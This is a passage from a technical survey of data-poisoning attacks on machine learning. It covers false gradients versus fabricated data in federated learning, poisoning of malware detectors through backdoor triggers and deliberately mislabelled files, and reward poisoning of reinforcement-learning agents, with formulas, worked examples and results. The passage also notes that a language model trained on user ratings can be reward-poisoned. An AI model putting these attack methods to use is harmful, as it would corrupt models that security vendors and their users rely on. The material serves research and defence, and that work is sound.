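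By the theorem, if an attacker can bring the global model to a chosen target with false gradients that settle to a fixed value, they can also bring it as close as they like with a fabricated data set, and vice versa. The proof assumes a constant learning rate and convex losses, which have no local minima for training to get stuck in. It also assumes that users who supply enough honest examples recover their own preferred model with high probability, whatever everyone else submits. Farhadkhani and colleagues prove that linear and logistic regression meet this last condition.

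The proof converts the gradient into a local model and then converts that model into data. Suppose each model has one parameter and λ is 1. Ten honest users have so much data that their local models stay at 0, and an attacker wants the global model at 1. When the global model is at 1, each honest user sends a gradient of 2 × (1 − 0) = 2, so the attacker has to send −20 to keep it there.

1. **From gradient to model.** A local model θ produces the gradient 2(1 − θ), which is −20 when θ = 11. The attacker can therefore report a local model of 11 in every round. The average of ten 0s and one 11 is indeed 1.
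2. **From model to data.** The attacker makes up inputs and labels them as a model with θ = 11 would. With a loss of ½(θx − y)² per example, 100 copies of the input 1 with the label 11 bring the local model to 10.8 and the global model to 0.98. More copies bring them closer to 11 and 1.

The second step works because the attacker's data eventually outweigh the penalty. Farhadkhani and colleagues add up the loss over each user's examples instead of averaging it, so users who submit more have more influence. Their theorem does not cover a server that caps the number of examples per user.

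The limit on robust aggregation therefore also applies to data poisoning, even if the server computes every gradient itself. With F attackers among N users, the unavoidable error is again F/(N − F), here multiplied by the largest difference between honest users' preferred models.

### The counter-gradient attack

Blanchard and colleagues' attack on plain averaging needs the other participants' gradients to hit a target exactly. Farhadkhani and colleagues' counter-gradient attack estimates them from public information. The server sends out the global model in every round, so the attacker can work out the sum of all gradients from how far the model moved. Subtracting their own leaves the honest sum. The attacker then assumes that the honest users will send the same sum again, and chooses the gradient that would take the model straight to the target:

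g(t) = (ρ(t) − target)/η − ĝ(t), where ĝ(t) = (ρ(t−1) − ρ(t))/η − g(t−1).

Here η is the learning rate and ĝ(t) is the estimate of the honest sum. Each step misses the target by η times the change in the honest sum since the previous round. Farhadkhani and colleagues prove that this error shrinks to zero with the squared penalty and a small enough learning rate.

The experiment used handwritten digits, with ten honest users who had 6,000 images each. The attacker's target model labeled every 0 as a 1, every 1 as a 2, and so on. The attack succeeded under the squared penalty but failed when the penalty was the plain distance, λ‖ρ − θ(n)‖. The gradient of a squared distance grows with the distance, so an attacker can gain more influence over the global model by reporting a more extreme local one. The gradient of a plain distance is never longer than λ, so the server can reject anything longer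 as impossible. In the one-parameter example, the plain distance makes the global model the median of the local ones, which stays at 0 whatever the attacker reports. The equivalence between false gradients and fabricated data holds for both penalties, so this change limits both.

### How many examples the attack takes

To turn the digit attack into data, Farhadkhani and colleagues created images that the attacker's local model found about equally likely to be any of the ten digits. Such images lie near the decision boundaries, so they carry the most information about where those boundaries are. With 2,000 of these images against 60,000 honest ones, the poisoned model adopted the attacker's labels.

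The figure of 2,000 understates the effort. Each image came with a probability for every digit, which an ordinary user could imitate only by submitting the image many times with different labels. The researchers also started training close to where they expected it to end, because convergence was slow. And many images had pixel values outside the valid range, so a simple check would have rejected them. With valid pixels, the attack took about 100,000 images in a test with only two honest users.

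In linear regression, a single example can reach any target. Its input has to grow in proportion to the number of users and its label in proportion to the square of that number, so the example would stand out. The attacker can avoid this by splitting the example into many of ordinary size.

*Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2023) explains why classifiers are harder to steer than regression models. For training to end at chosen weights w, the gradients of the clean and poisoned data must cancel at w. If a model with weights w misclassifies the clean data, the gradients of those data push the weights strongly away from w. The poisoned data must push them back, so their labels must agree with the model's predictions at w. But examples that a model already classifies correctly produce only small gradients.

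In logistic regression with two classes, the dot product of w with one example's gradient cannot fall below about −0.28. If it averages c over the clean data, the attacker needs at least c/0.28 poisoned examples per clean example to cancel it. For c = 0.14, that is at least one for every two clean examples. Farhadkhani and colleagues' theorem is consistent with this minimum because it lets the attacker submit as much data as necessary. Regression with numeric labels has no such minimum because the attacker can make a label any number.

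Lu and colleagues also compared direct changes to a network's weights with an earlier data poisoning attack. The network recognised handwritten digits with 99.1% accuracy. Directly changing its weights by half their overall size lowered this to 73.2%. Adding 3% poisoned data changed the weights by more, 74% of their size, but to less harmful values, so accuracy fell only to 98.0%.

### Searching for images that match a gradient

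The equivalence theorem does not cover deep networks. Swapping two neurons along with their connections changes the weights but not what the network computes, so training has no single preferred model to recover. Farhadkhani and colleagues attacked the last layer of an image network, but they submitted internal features instead of images, which they acknowledge is not quite data poisoning.

Bouaziz and colleagues attack the whole network through gradient inversion, a technique from privacy research. An eavesdropper who sees a participant's gradient adjusts the pixels of a made-up image until it produces a similar gradient, which can reveal the participant's private image. The eavesdropper knows that a matching image exists, but there may be no image that produces the harmful gradient a poisoner wants.

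The toy malware detector from the start of this report has the same limitation. With its original weight of 1 and bias of 0, suppose the attacker wants a gradient of −1.76 for the weight and 0.88 for the bias. No single example produces this gradient. An example with x = −2 and the label "benign" gives −0.24 and 0.12, which has exactly the right direction but is only about a seventh as long, so the attacker would need seven or eight copies.

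A neural network is much harder to match, even in direction. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers to adjust, while the network that Bouaziz and colleagues attacked has 1.6 million weights. Their attacker settles for a resemblance and repeats the following at every training step:

1. Read the current weights and compute gradients on a separate set of similar images, since the honest batch is hidden.
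2. Choose a harmful gradient.
3. Adjust the poisoned images to make their average gradient more like the harmful one, resetting any pixel that leaves the valid range.
4. Add the finished images to the batch.

The experiments used three kinds of harmful gradient. Gradient ascent makes the batch's combined gradient point away from the honest one, so training increases the loss. The orthogonal attack puts the two at right angles, which should stall training. The third, A Little Is Enough, shifts the honest gradient by a multiple of its normal spread.

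### What the images achieved

When the attacker could send these gradients directly and the server used a plain average, all three attacks reduced the network to random guessing with only 1% of each batch. Images were less effective. With plain gradient descent, images based on A Little Is Enough made three of four runs diverge at 1% of each batch, while the other two attacks slowed training slightly at most.

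With Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent that rescales each step by the recent size of the gradients, the images only slowed training and lowered the network's best validation accuracy. The table gives that accuracy and the epoch (pass through the data) in which the network reached it.

| Share of each batch | Gradient ascent | Orthogonal | A Little Is Enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 67.1%, epoch 4 | 67.1%, epoch 4 | 67.1%, epoch 4 |
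| 1% | 66.4%, epoch 5 | 66.4%, epoch 5 | 66.3%, epoch 6 |
| 10% | 63.6%, epoch 19 | 63.9%, epoch 14 | 65.7%, epoch 10 |
| 20% | 61.2%, epoch 34 | 62.5%, epoch 17 | 62.1%, epoch 22 |

Bouaziz and colleagues explain that Adam's rescaling prevents training from diverging abruptly, but that can't be the whole explanation, because false gradients defeated Adam at 1%. Presumably the images matched those gradients too loosely. A delay can still be expensive for a large model's operator, who pays for every extra epoch.

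Multi-Krum, which averages only the gradients closest to one another, gave partial protection. Bouaziz and colleagues set it to tolerate attackers in 10% of the batch and counted how many poisoned images got past it.

| Share of each batch | Gradient ascent | Orthogonal | A Little Is Enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0% | 0% | 92% |
| 5% | 0.02% | 0.03% | 91% |
| 10% | 0.2% | 18% | 97% |
| 20% | 91% | 85% | 87% |

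The images based on A Little Is Enough passed the filter because their gradients resembled honest ones, and at 5% of each batch they sharply reduced accuracy. Images that passed the filter did not always do much harm, though. A gradient close to the honest ones is easier to produce with a real image and harder to filter out, but it has less effect in a single step.

These images were valid only in the sense that they were proper image files. The attacker could give them any label, and they did not have to look like anything. The attack was strongest when pixels could take any value, and it became weaker when Bouaziz and colleagues required each image to stay close to a real photograph. The operator can also limit the damage by keeping the version of the model with the best validation accuracy instead of the last one.

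The attack was less successful on a small vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches) trained with Adam. A Little Is Enough only slowed the training down. The other two attacks made the model useless, but only when the attacker controlled a large share of each batch.

### Poison that needs no view of the training

The attack's most demanding requirement is that the attacker see the current weights at every step. Few outsiders can. A service that takes thousands of training steps between releases shows its users only occasional snapshots of the weights, if any. The attacker also has to solve a new search problem before each batch closes. In the 2025 journal version of their paper, Bouaziz and colleagues call someone with these abilities a worst-case attacker. They did not test attackers who estimate the weights with a surrogate model or who can recompute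 the poison only occasionally.

*Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) describes an older attack that doesn't need that view. It also searches for images with a chosen gradient, but the search finishes before the victim starts training. The aim is to get one particular image misclassified, say an otter as a dog. The attacker slightly alters real pictures of dogs so that their average gradient points in the same direction as the gradient the otter would produce if it were labelled "dog". The dog pictures keep their correct labels. As long as the two gradients point in broadly similar directions, each sufficiently small training step on the dogs also moves the network towards calling the otter a dog.

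Geiping and colleagues compute the match on a single, already trained surrogate and rely on it to hold for the weights the victim passes through. On CIFAR-10, altering 1% of the data set worked 90% of the time against newly trained networks of the same design. On ImageNet, which has over a million photographs, altering 0.05% of the images worked 80% of the time, with no pixel value changed by more than 8 out of 255.

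The poison transferred less well to other designs. In a benchmark with smaller changes to the CIFAR-10 images, it worked 45% of the time on the surrogate's design but only 8% of the time on an older one called VGG11. Using several designs as surrogates raised the success rate on VGG11 to 35%. Adding noise to the victim's gradients, a technique from privacy research, reduced the poison's success rate to below 15% only when it also lowered ordinary accuracy by more than 20 percentage points.

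Fixed poison can work here because causing a single wrong answer requires a small, consistent push in one direction, and the rest of the network can train normally. To ruin the whole model, the attacker has to overcome the gradients from clean data throughout training, and those keep changing.

### Changing nothing but labels

*Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi, 2025) restricts the attacker further. The attacker still sees the weights and gradients in every round, but can only change some of the labels and cannot add or alter images. Someone who has compromised a labelling tool could be in this position.

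In the toy detector, flipping an example's label either adds x to its weight gradient and 1 to its bias gradient or subtracts those amounts, whatever the current score. The attacker can therefore calculate the effect of every possible flip, rank the flips by how far each would turn the batch's gradient against the honest one, and make the most harmful ones. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi prove that for logistic regression under plain averaging, this is the best choice for a single step, though not necessarily for all of training.

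On handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, the chosen flips generally lowered accuracy more than the same number of random ones. They often did more harm when the attacker could pick from a larger share of the batch, even with the same number of flips. The resulting gradients were at most 3% longer than clean ones on average, so clipping long gradients would hardly affect them.

The attack also worked against the median and the trimmed mean, where its effect on a small network approached that of A Little Is Enough. However, the comparison favours label flipping because it matches the share of flipped labels with the share of dishonest participants, and someone who flips 5% of the labels may have chosen them from a much larger share of the data. The trimmed mean also dropped only the top and bottom 10% of values, while the attacks ranged from 5% to 45%, so most tests exceeded what it could handle.

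### Where false gradients remain stronger

A theoretical result suggests that false gradients keep an advantage over poisoned data under robust aggregation. In *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning*, Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2025) split a model's error into its error on the honest training data and its additional error on new data. Earlier research had found that false gradients and poisoned data can increase the training error by similar amounts. Boudou and colleagues prove that false gradients can increase the additional error more.

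The two kinds of attack can be compared by how much the final model changes when one honest training example changes. Suppose f of n participants are attackers, and the server averages the n − f gradients that agree best. An attacker who sends gradients can watch the traffic and behave one way if a certain example is present and the opposite way if it is not. This turns a tiny difference in the data into a large difference in the model. An attacker who has committed to a data set beforehand cannot switch, and the loss function limits the size of that data's gradients.

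For convex losses, with f attackers among n participants, the ratio between the two kinds of harm grows at least in proportion to (n − f)/√(f(n − 2f)). This expression equals 2 when a third of the participants are attackers and about 16 when 499 of 1,000 are. The proof does not cover cases where fewer than a third are attackers. In simulations with 15 participants, false gradients also did more harm below that threshold, but it is unknown whether the gap grows with the number of participants.

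Boudou and colleagues say the equivalence that Farhadkhani and colleagues proved does not extend to robust aggregation. Their result is also compatible with Bouaziz and colleagues' experiments on gradient inversion, because Boudou and colleagues' data poisoner has to fix the data in advance, while the one in the experiments can respond to the model at every step. In the theorem, the attacker who sends gradients therefore has two advantages over the data poisoner, sending arbitrary numbers and reacting to the training, and it is unclear how much each contributes.

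A server could remove both advantages by requiring a zero-knowledge proof that each update was computed from data the participant committed to earlier. This cryptographic proof would not reveal the data. However, as Boudou and colleagues point out, a participant could still commit to poisoned data.

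## Making a malware detector miss one chosen file

Malware authors can send a commercial detector files that someone else labels, but they can't send it false gradients. Their aim is also narrower than ruining the model, because an author benefits from a detector that misses one program and works normally on everything else.

### Where the files and labels come from

Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020), in *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*, say that training a detector takes tens to hundreds of millions of labelled files. One reason is that harmless software is extremely varied, and a detector trained on too little of it raises false alarms. To get enough files, security companies use public scanning platforms, where anyone can upload them. Antivirus companies also collect files from millions of customers' computers, according to Yang, Chen and colleagues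 (2022) in *Jigsaw Puzzle*.

Nobody can inspect that many files by hand, so the platforms run a pool of antivirus engines on each one. Whoever builds the training set decides how many engines must flag a file for it to be labeled malicious. In Drebin, a well-known set of Android apps, an app counts as malicious if at least two of ten engines flag it. In EMBER, a set of Windows programs, a file counts as malicious only if at least 40 engines flag it. Outsiders do not control these engines, so many attacks on malware detectors use clean-label poisoning.

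Correct labels often arrive late because automated tests that run each file in isolation cannot keep up with daily submissions, as Alam, Piplai and Rastogi (2025) explain in *ADAPT*. Some detectors train on their own confident predictions instead, which can make them less accurate even without an attacker. DroidEvolver, an Android detector that updated itself this way, deteriorated suddenly when researchers tested it with a realistic mix of harmless and malicious apps. It had been training on its own mistakes, a problem known as self-poisoning. If an attacker got one file past such a detector, later updates might reinforce the mistake.

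Yang, Chen and colleagues observe that malware writers have little reason to protect one another's work, so an attacker only needs to hide their own. This is also less conspicuous, because if a whole family of related malware started getting through, the vendor could notice by rechecking a few known examples after retraining. A rise in false alarms would also attract attention, because they are expensive for security companies.

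### Moving the boundary or planting a trigger

An attacker can hide a file by moving the decision boundary around it or by planting a trigger in it. A simplified detector shows the difference. It adds up the weights of an app's features, subtracts 2, and flags the app if the result is above 0. If the attacker's app has three features with weights of 3, 0.5 and 0.5, the result is 2, so the detector flags it.

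The attacker can leave this app unchanged and submit harmless apps that share its features. Training on them makes the detector treat those features as weaker evidence of malware. If the weights fall to 1.4, 0.2 and 0.2, the total is −0.2 and the detector misses the app. The detector also gives lower scores to other malware with those features, so an attacker who lowers the weights too far will make it miss other malicious apps too.

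Alternatively, the attacker can pick a feature that almost no legitimate file has and submit harmless apps that all have it. This is a backdoor attack, and the feature is its trigger. If training gives the trigger a weight of −3, adding it to the malicious app lowers the total from 2 to −1. Files without the trigger keep their old scores, so ordinary accuracy tests show nothing unusual. The attacker must be able to add the trigger to the malicious file without breaking it. The trigger would also hide other people's malware that contained it, if that malware's total was 3 or less without it.

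### StingRay and the value of secret features

StingRay, the attack that Suciu and colleagues built to test their FAIL model, moves the detector's decision boundary and leaves the target unchanged. To make the poison, the attacker takes harmless apps that already resemble the target and adds a few more of the target's features, but not so many that the apps start to look malicious.

Suciu and colleagues attacked their own reconstruction of the Drebin detector, a linear model like the one above but with 545,333 features. Each of 1,717 attempts could use up to 425 poisoned apps, or 0.5% of the training set. When the attacker had full knowledge of the detector and its data, half the attempts succeeded. The successful ones used 77 poisoned apps on average, and the detector's overall performance fell by only about 1%.

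Attackers with less knowledge or control did worse, and their own tests on a surrogate model often misled them.

| What the attacker lacks | Success on the surrogate | Success on the real detector |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 50% |
| Knowledge of 40% of the features | 77% | 12% |
| Knowledge of 80% of the features | 79% | 3% |
| 90% of the training data | 69% | 27% |
| Control over about 60% of the features | 32% | 32% |

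Keeping features secret hindered the attack most, which supports security companies' practice of hiding them. An attacker who knew 60% of the features would have overestimated the number of successes by a factor of about six.

The poisoned apps also have to keep their harmless labels. To test this, Suciu and colleagues submitted 19,632 of them to VirusTotal. About 40% were made from apps that Drebin lists as harmless but VirusTotal by then rated malicious, probably because antivirus engines had begun to detect them. Of the other 11,847 poisoned apps, VirusTotal rated 89% harmless. An attacker could therefore get most of the poisoned apps labelled harmless, but only by starting from apps that the engines still rated harmless.

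Existing filters did little to stop the StingRay attack. One filter, which rejects training apps that noticeably lower accuracy on their own, undid none of the 97 successful attacks because each poisoned app has little effect by itself. A modified filter that was given the app the detector had misclassified undid only 15% of them.

### Triggers in malicious files

Severi and colleagues planted a trigger that could hide any malware carrying it. They chose the trigger with a method from explainable machine learning that estimates how strongly each feature pushes a prediction towards "malicious" or "harmless". These estimates show where the detector has little evidence either way and where it already leans towards "harmless". In both places, a fairly small number of poisoned files can have a large effect.

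The main experiment used the EMBER dataset and a detector made of decision trees. The attacker chose values for 8 of the 2,351 features as the trigger and added it to 6,000 harmless files, or 1% of the training set. The researchers then added the trigger to malware that a clean detector had caught without it, and the poisoned detector caught less than 3% of these files. Its accuracy on other files barely changed. This attacker could see the model and the training data and could set features freely, which isn't possible when the programs have to keep working.

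Only 17 of the features could be changed in arbitrary Windows programs without breaking the programs. An attacker limited to these features needed poison to make up about 2% of the training set for a similar effect. When the attacker also had to design the trigger on a surrogate model, the detector still caught about 55% of malware carrying the trigger. When the attacker also had only a fifth of the training data, the attack lowered detection by about 11% with poison at 1% of the data set and by about 40% with poison at 4%.

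In *Being Single Has Benefits. Instance Poisoning to Deceive Malware Classifiers* (2020), Shapira, Rosenberg and colleagues aimed to hide a single malicious file. The attacker only had to submit harmless files containing the trigger and add the same trigger to the target file, and did not need to know the model. They repeated the attack for 23,400 malicious files from 234 families.

| Detector | Poison needed to halve detection | Poison needed for zero detection | Overall accuracy at zero detection |
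|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 3.7% of the training set | 7.5% | 94.91% |
| Decision trees | 4.1% | 8.7% | 97.12% |

Overall accuracy fell by less than one percentage point in both cases. According to the paper's abstract, the attack reduced detection from 99.23% to 0%. But in the body of the paper, 99.23% is how often a defence caught attacks on whole malware families, so only the 0% is well supported. In a separate test with 8% poison, the detector also missed real copies of the WannaCry ransomware that carried the trigger.

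The main objection to this attack is that it needs so much poison. In EMBER's training set of 600,000 files, 7.5% is about 45,000 files. Shapira and colleagues estimate that poisoning a real vendor's data would take a few million files, which an attacker might submit through a large network of hijacked computers. They say the attack needs this much poison because an attacker can safely change only a few features.

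It is also unclear how well the attack singles out one file. Shapira and colleagues checked that the detector still caught other malware, but they tested only malware without the trigger. Another attacker's malware with the same trigger might also have escaped detection.

Yang, Chen and colleagues designed a trigger to work only in combination with traits that one malware author's programs share, and tested it on 149,534 Android apps. Other authors' malware with the trigger was much less likely to pass as harmless than the chosen author's.

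This selectivity also makes the backdoor harder to find. A trigger that hides any malware changes the model's behaviour broadly. A second model, trained to tell clean models from backdoored ones, can often detect that change. Against the stealthiest version of Severi and colleagues' attack, this check scored 0.919, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The selective trigger evaded the check, although implementing the trigger in real apps made the attack slightly easier to detect.

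Tian, Qiu and colleagues (2023) tested eight defences against triggers in malware in *Sparsity Brings Vulnerabilities* and found their effect disappointing. Compressing the feature space made models more robust and made some of the failed defences work.

### Poisoning through antivirus labels

All these attacks accept the label that the antivirus engines assign. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead exploits the engines' mistakes. The engines rely heavily on matching specific known patterns, while a learned detector combines evidence from much more of the file. Two files can therefore look almost identical to the detector but get opposite labels from the engines.

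Such a pair reintroduces the false label from the toy malware detector. If a near-copy of a malicious program enters the training set labeled "harmless", the detector learns to classify similar programs as harmless. It then misses the original program, which needs no modification or trigger. The attacker doesn't have to assign any labels, but this isn't clean-label poisoning because the labels are wrong.

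The attacker in this study can submit files to a labelling service and see the verdicts, but knows nothing about the detector that will train on the labelled files. Yang, Wang and colleagues simulated the service with 13 antivirus engines. They then trained eight detectors that represent files in different ways, including as raw bytes, graphs and images. The data came from 241,070 Windows programs. The attacker's targets were 30 malicious programs for the detectors to miss and 30 harmless ones for them to flag.

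The table gives the average success rate across the eight detectors.

| Poisoned files per target | Share of the training set per target | Share for all 60 targets | Malware missed | Harmless software flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.004% | 0.22% | 54.17% | 58.33% |
| 25 | 0.015% | 0.96% | 83.73% | 80.42% |
| 100 | 0.06% | 3.71% | 96.66% | 87.50% |

With 100 files per target, the average over all 60 targets was 92.08%. Each target's poison was about 0.06% of the training data, but the detectors trained on the poison for every target at once, which made up 3.71%. Two further tests used a single target each, WannaCry and a component of Kaspersky's antivirus software, and all eight detectors misclassified both at 0.06%. This suggests that 0.06% is enough by itself, although two files are a small sample.

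The detectors' performance on other files hardly changed. Their average F1 score, which accounts for both missed malware and false alarms, fell by at most 0.15 percentage points from 97.43%.

Six defences also did little to stop the attack. The most effective on average removed the 5% of files in each class whose training loss looked most suspicious, but the attack still succeeded 82.14% of the time. These defences mostly look for files that stand out, but the poisoned files closely resemble normal ones.

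Limiting how many near-identical files enter the training set would be simpler and might work better, since the 100 files for each target are slight variants of one another. Yang, Wang and colleagues recommend this but did not test it. Their experiments assume that every poisoned file reaches the training set with its false label intact, but a real vendor might remove duplicates or scan files again later.

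### What the VirusTotal test confirmed

The simulated service labelled a file harmless only if all 13 engines agreed, so the attacker had to fool every engine to hide malware. Yang, Wang and colleagues submitted altered versions of the 60 targets to VirusTotal, which has more than 70 engines, to see whether the labels would change there too.

| Files submitted | Average detections before | Average detections after |
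|---|---|---|
| 30 harmless programs | 0 | 25.90 |
| 30 malicious programs | 52.40 | 29.43 |

People who build training sets commonly label a file as malicious if about ten or more engines flag it. On average, far more engines than that flagged the altered harmless programs, so these could enter a training set as malware. The altered malware lost nearly half its detections but stayed far above the threshold, so it would have kept its correct label.

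The test therefore confirmed that an outsider can get harmless software mislabelled on a real platform, but it did not show that the same approach can make malware look harmless there. Yang, Wang and colleagues think covering more engines may be feasible because they had to change little for each one. The test covered only the labels, so it did not show whether any company trains on such files.

### Getting harmless software flagged

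The evidence is thus stronger for the threat of false flagging, in which a detector learns to block a legitimate program. This harms the program's developer and its users, who may lose access to software they need. An attacker only has to submit altered copies of the program. The Kaspersky test suggests that even security software could be a target.

*Trust Under Siege* (2025) demonstrated an earlier version of this attack on Android. Its tool, AndroVenom, produced harmless apps that antivirus engines consistently labelled malicious. The attacker could also choose which malware family the engines assigned them to. The attack relied on a part of Android apps that antivirus engines scan but common learned detectors ignore, so an app's label changed while the features a detector trained on stayed the same.

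Because the earlier attack depends on the part that the detector ignores, defenders can counter it fairly directly by making the detector examine that part. The newer attack on Windows detectors does not need a known blind spot like this, so adding one missing feature would not stop it.

In the simulation with 13 engines, getting harmless software flagged as malware was harder than hiding malware, with success rates of 87.50% and 96.66% respectively. Yang, Wang and colleagues suspect that the changes needed to trigger several engines made the poisoned copies less similar to the original. With Microsoft Defender as the only source of labels, the rates were almost equal, at 97.47% and 98.36%. The labelling rule made false flagging easier, because one engine's verdict was enough to label a file malicious. Requiring more engines to agree would make harmless files harder to mislabel but malware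 easier to hide.

### How drift detectors choose files for review

Malware that fools the classifier may still reach a human analyst, because some operators also run a drift detector, which ranks new files by how poorly they fit the training data. Analysts examine the k highest-ranked files, block any malware they find, and add the files to the next training set with correct labels. In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) counted an attack as successful only if the malware both fooled the classifier and stayed out of the top k.

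They tested two drift detectors. CADE uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses each file's features into a short code and then tries to reconstruct the features from it. Training pulls the codes of each class together and pushes the two classes apart. CADE then calculates an anomaly score for each class,

|d − m| / (b × m),

where d is the distance from the file's code to the centre of the class, m is the median distance for training files in that class, and b is a constant. The lowest score counts, so a file ranks high only if it fits neither class. Suppose m is 2 for both classes and b is 1. A file at distances of 3 and 12 from the two centres scores 0.5, while one at distances of 10 and 12 scores 4 and is more likely to go to an analyst.

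Transcendent instead measures how well a file fits a class by its distance from a boundary between the classes. For each class, it calculates a p-value, the share of that class's training files that fit the class no better than the new file does. It then scores the file by multiplying the p-value for the predicted class by one minus the p-value for the other class, and sends the files with the lowest scores to analysts. A file with p-values of 0.6 for "harmless" and 0.1 for "malicious" scores 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. A file with p-values of 0.05 and 0.02 scores about 0.05, so it goes to an analyst first.

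In the main Windows test, analysts could examine 500 of 6,212 new files, or about 8%. The attacker knew a tenth of the original training data, used a surrogate model to design a trigger, and added the trigger to harmless files. These files entered the next training set correctly labeled as harmless.

### Why more poison can backfire

Adding more poison helped the attacker slightly or made little difference against the classifier alone, but it sometimes lowered the success rate against the classifier and drift detector together.

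Yang, Lie and Papernot attribute this to the autoencoder's two training goals. It has to place the poisoned files' codes near the centre of the harmless class to group them with other harmless files, but it also has to keep those codes distinct to reconstruct each file accurately. Room near the centre is limited, so when there are many poisoned files, the autoencoder moves files with the trigger further out. Malware with the trigger moves out with them and starts to look like drift.

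The measurements fit this explanation. In one Windows test with a small autoencoder, raising the number of poisoned files from 100 to 1,000 roughly doubled their average distance from the centre of the harmless files, from 1.15 to 2.33. With a larger autoencoder, which has more capacity, the distance fell slightly, from 0.63 to 0.59. On Android data, which have many more features, the distance grew even with the larger autoencoder. The effect also depended on the trigger's design, and in some tests with the small autoencoder, more poison brought the files closer to the centre.

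An attacker who can't see which files go to analysts would have trouble telling when to stop adding poison. However, the researchers added only poisoned files when they retrained the models. A real update would also include new unpoisoned files, which could change how much poison an attacker can add.

Poisoning was also not always necessary. Malware carrying the largest triggers fooled an unpoisoned classifier about 95–100% of the time, so the trigger alone worked as an ordinary evasion attack. Poisoning made more difference when the attacker could change only 50 features of an Android app, raising the success rate from about 72% to 87%.

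## Stopping a reinforcement-learning agent from learning

A reinforcement-learning agent partly determines its own training data, because its choices affect what it sees next, whereas a malware detector's verdicts have little effect on which files people send it. If poisoned rewards steer the agent away from a good option early on, it may rarely try that option again and never collect the data that would correct the mistake.

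At each step, the agent observes a state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state. Its regret is the total reward it has lost compared with following the best policy from the start. A "no-regret" learner's regret grows more slowly than the number of steps, so its average regret per step shrinks towards zero.

An attacker can poison a reinforcement-learning agent's rewards, observations or actions. *Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics* (Sun, Huo and Huang, 2020) illustrates this with a system that recommends products, where the state might be a user's profile, the action a recommendation and the reward a click. An attacker could poison the rewards by faking or blocking clicks, the observations by raising a teenager's recorded age, or the actions by slipping a fake recommendation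 into the agent's list. Reward poisoning is also possible when a language model trains on users' ratings.

Some attackers want to stop the agent from ever learning a good policy (denial of service), while others want to force it to learn a policy they chose. Denial of service succeeds if the agent learns any bad policy, but Sun and colleagues point out that an attacker who doesn't know the environment must first work out which behaviour is bad.

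### Making the worse action look better

Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two actions with rewards of 1.0 and 0.6. An attacker subtracts 0.5 from the reward whenever the agent takes the better action. That action then seems to give only 0.5, so the agent settles on the worse one. From then on, the attacker has to change a reward only when the agent tries the better action again.

The sum of all the attacker's changes to rewards depends on how the agent explores. The table is based on the assumption that the agent tries the better action √T times in T steps.

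| Steps | Tries of the better action | Attacker's total cost | Share of rewards altered | Agent's true loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 50 | 1% | 3,960 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 500 | 0.1% | 399,600 |

The attacker's cost is sublinear (it grows more slowly than the number of steps). The agent's loss grows almost in proportion to the steps, but it doesn't show in the recorded rewards, because they average about 0.6 and nearly all are genuine. If an agent acted at random on a fixed 10% of steps, it would keep trying the better action on 5% of all steps, and the attacker's cost would average 0.025 per step for as long as training continued.

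Attacks are harder to plan when actions lead to new states. Luring the agent into a less rewarding action can backfire if that action leads to a state with much higher rewards. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, random poisoning sometimes helped the agent learn.

### The smallest change that works

In *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020) study how much an attacker must be able to change each reward to force a policy. In the two-action example, the attacker could lower the better reward and raise the worse one, so changing each by just over 0.2, half the gap between them, would be enough. But the attacker would then have to alter the reward at every step, even after the agent had switched. Zhang and colleagues count the steps on which the agent's policy differs from the target, so these continued alterations don't count against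 the attack.

Their agent uses Q-learning. It keeps a table with a value Q(s, a) for each action a in each state s, which estimates the total future reward. After each step, it updates one entry:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α (r + δ + γ max Q(s′, a′)).

Here r is the true reward, δ is the attacker's change, s′ is the next state and α is the learning rate. The maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

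An attacker who can change each reward by at most Δ can shift an action's value by up to Δ/(1 − γ), because the change recurs at every later step. Lowering the best action's value and raising the target action's value can therefore close a gap of twice that size. Let G be the largest gap the attacker has to close in any state. Zhang and colleagues prove that no attack can keep the agent on the target policy if Δ is below (1 − γ)G/2, and that a fixed rule for changing rewards works if Δ is above (1 + γ)G/2. Both thresholds equal G/2 when γ is 0, as in the two-action example.

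They illustrated the thresholds with five states in a row. Each move left or right gives a reward of −0.1, and reaching the goal at the right-hand end gives a reward of 1. The attacker wants the agent to turn left at the left-hand end and walk into the wall. With γ = 0.9, G is about 0.139.

| Largest change to each reward | What the theory shows |
|---|---|
| Below 0.0069 | The agent eventually learns the correct policy |
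| 0.0069 to 0.132 | The proofs leave the outcome open |
| Above 0.132 | A fixed rule for changing rewards forces the target policy |
| About 1 or more | An adaptive attacker can force it quickly |

Simulated attacks still worked at a limit of 0.1, so the threshold of 0.132 is sufficient but not necessary. Zhang and colleagues did not test limits below the lower threshold. Their proof for that threshold also requires a learning rate that shrinks over time, but their simulated agents used a constant rate of 0.9.

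### What an adaptive attacker gains

An adaptive attacker sees the agent's table and can choose each change based on its current values. Suppose the table in the two-action example starts with the correct values, 1.0 and 0.6, and the learning rate is 0.5. A fixed penalty of 0.5 lowers the better action's value to 0.75, then 0.625, then 0.5625, so the agent takes that action three times before switching. An adaptive attacker can subtract 0.82 the first time, which lowers the value to 0.59 and makes the agent switch after one update.

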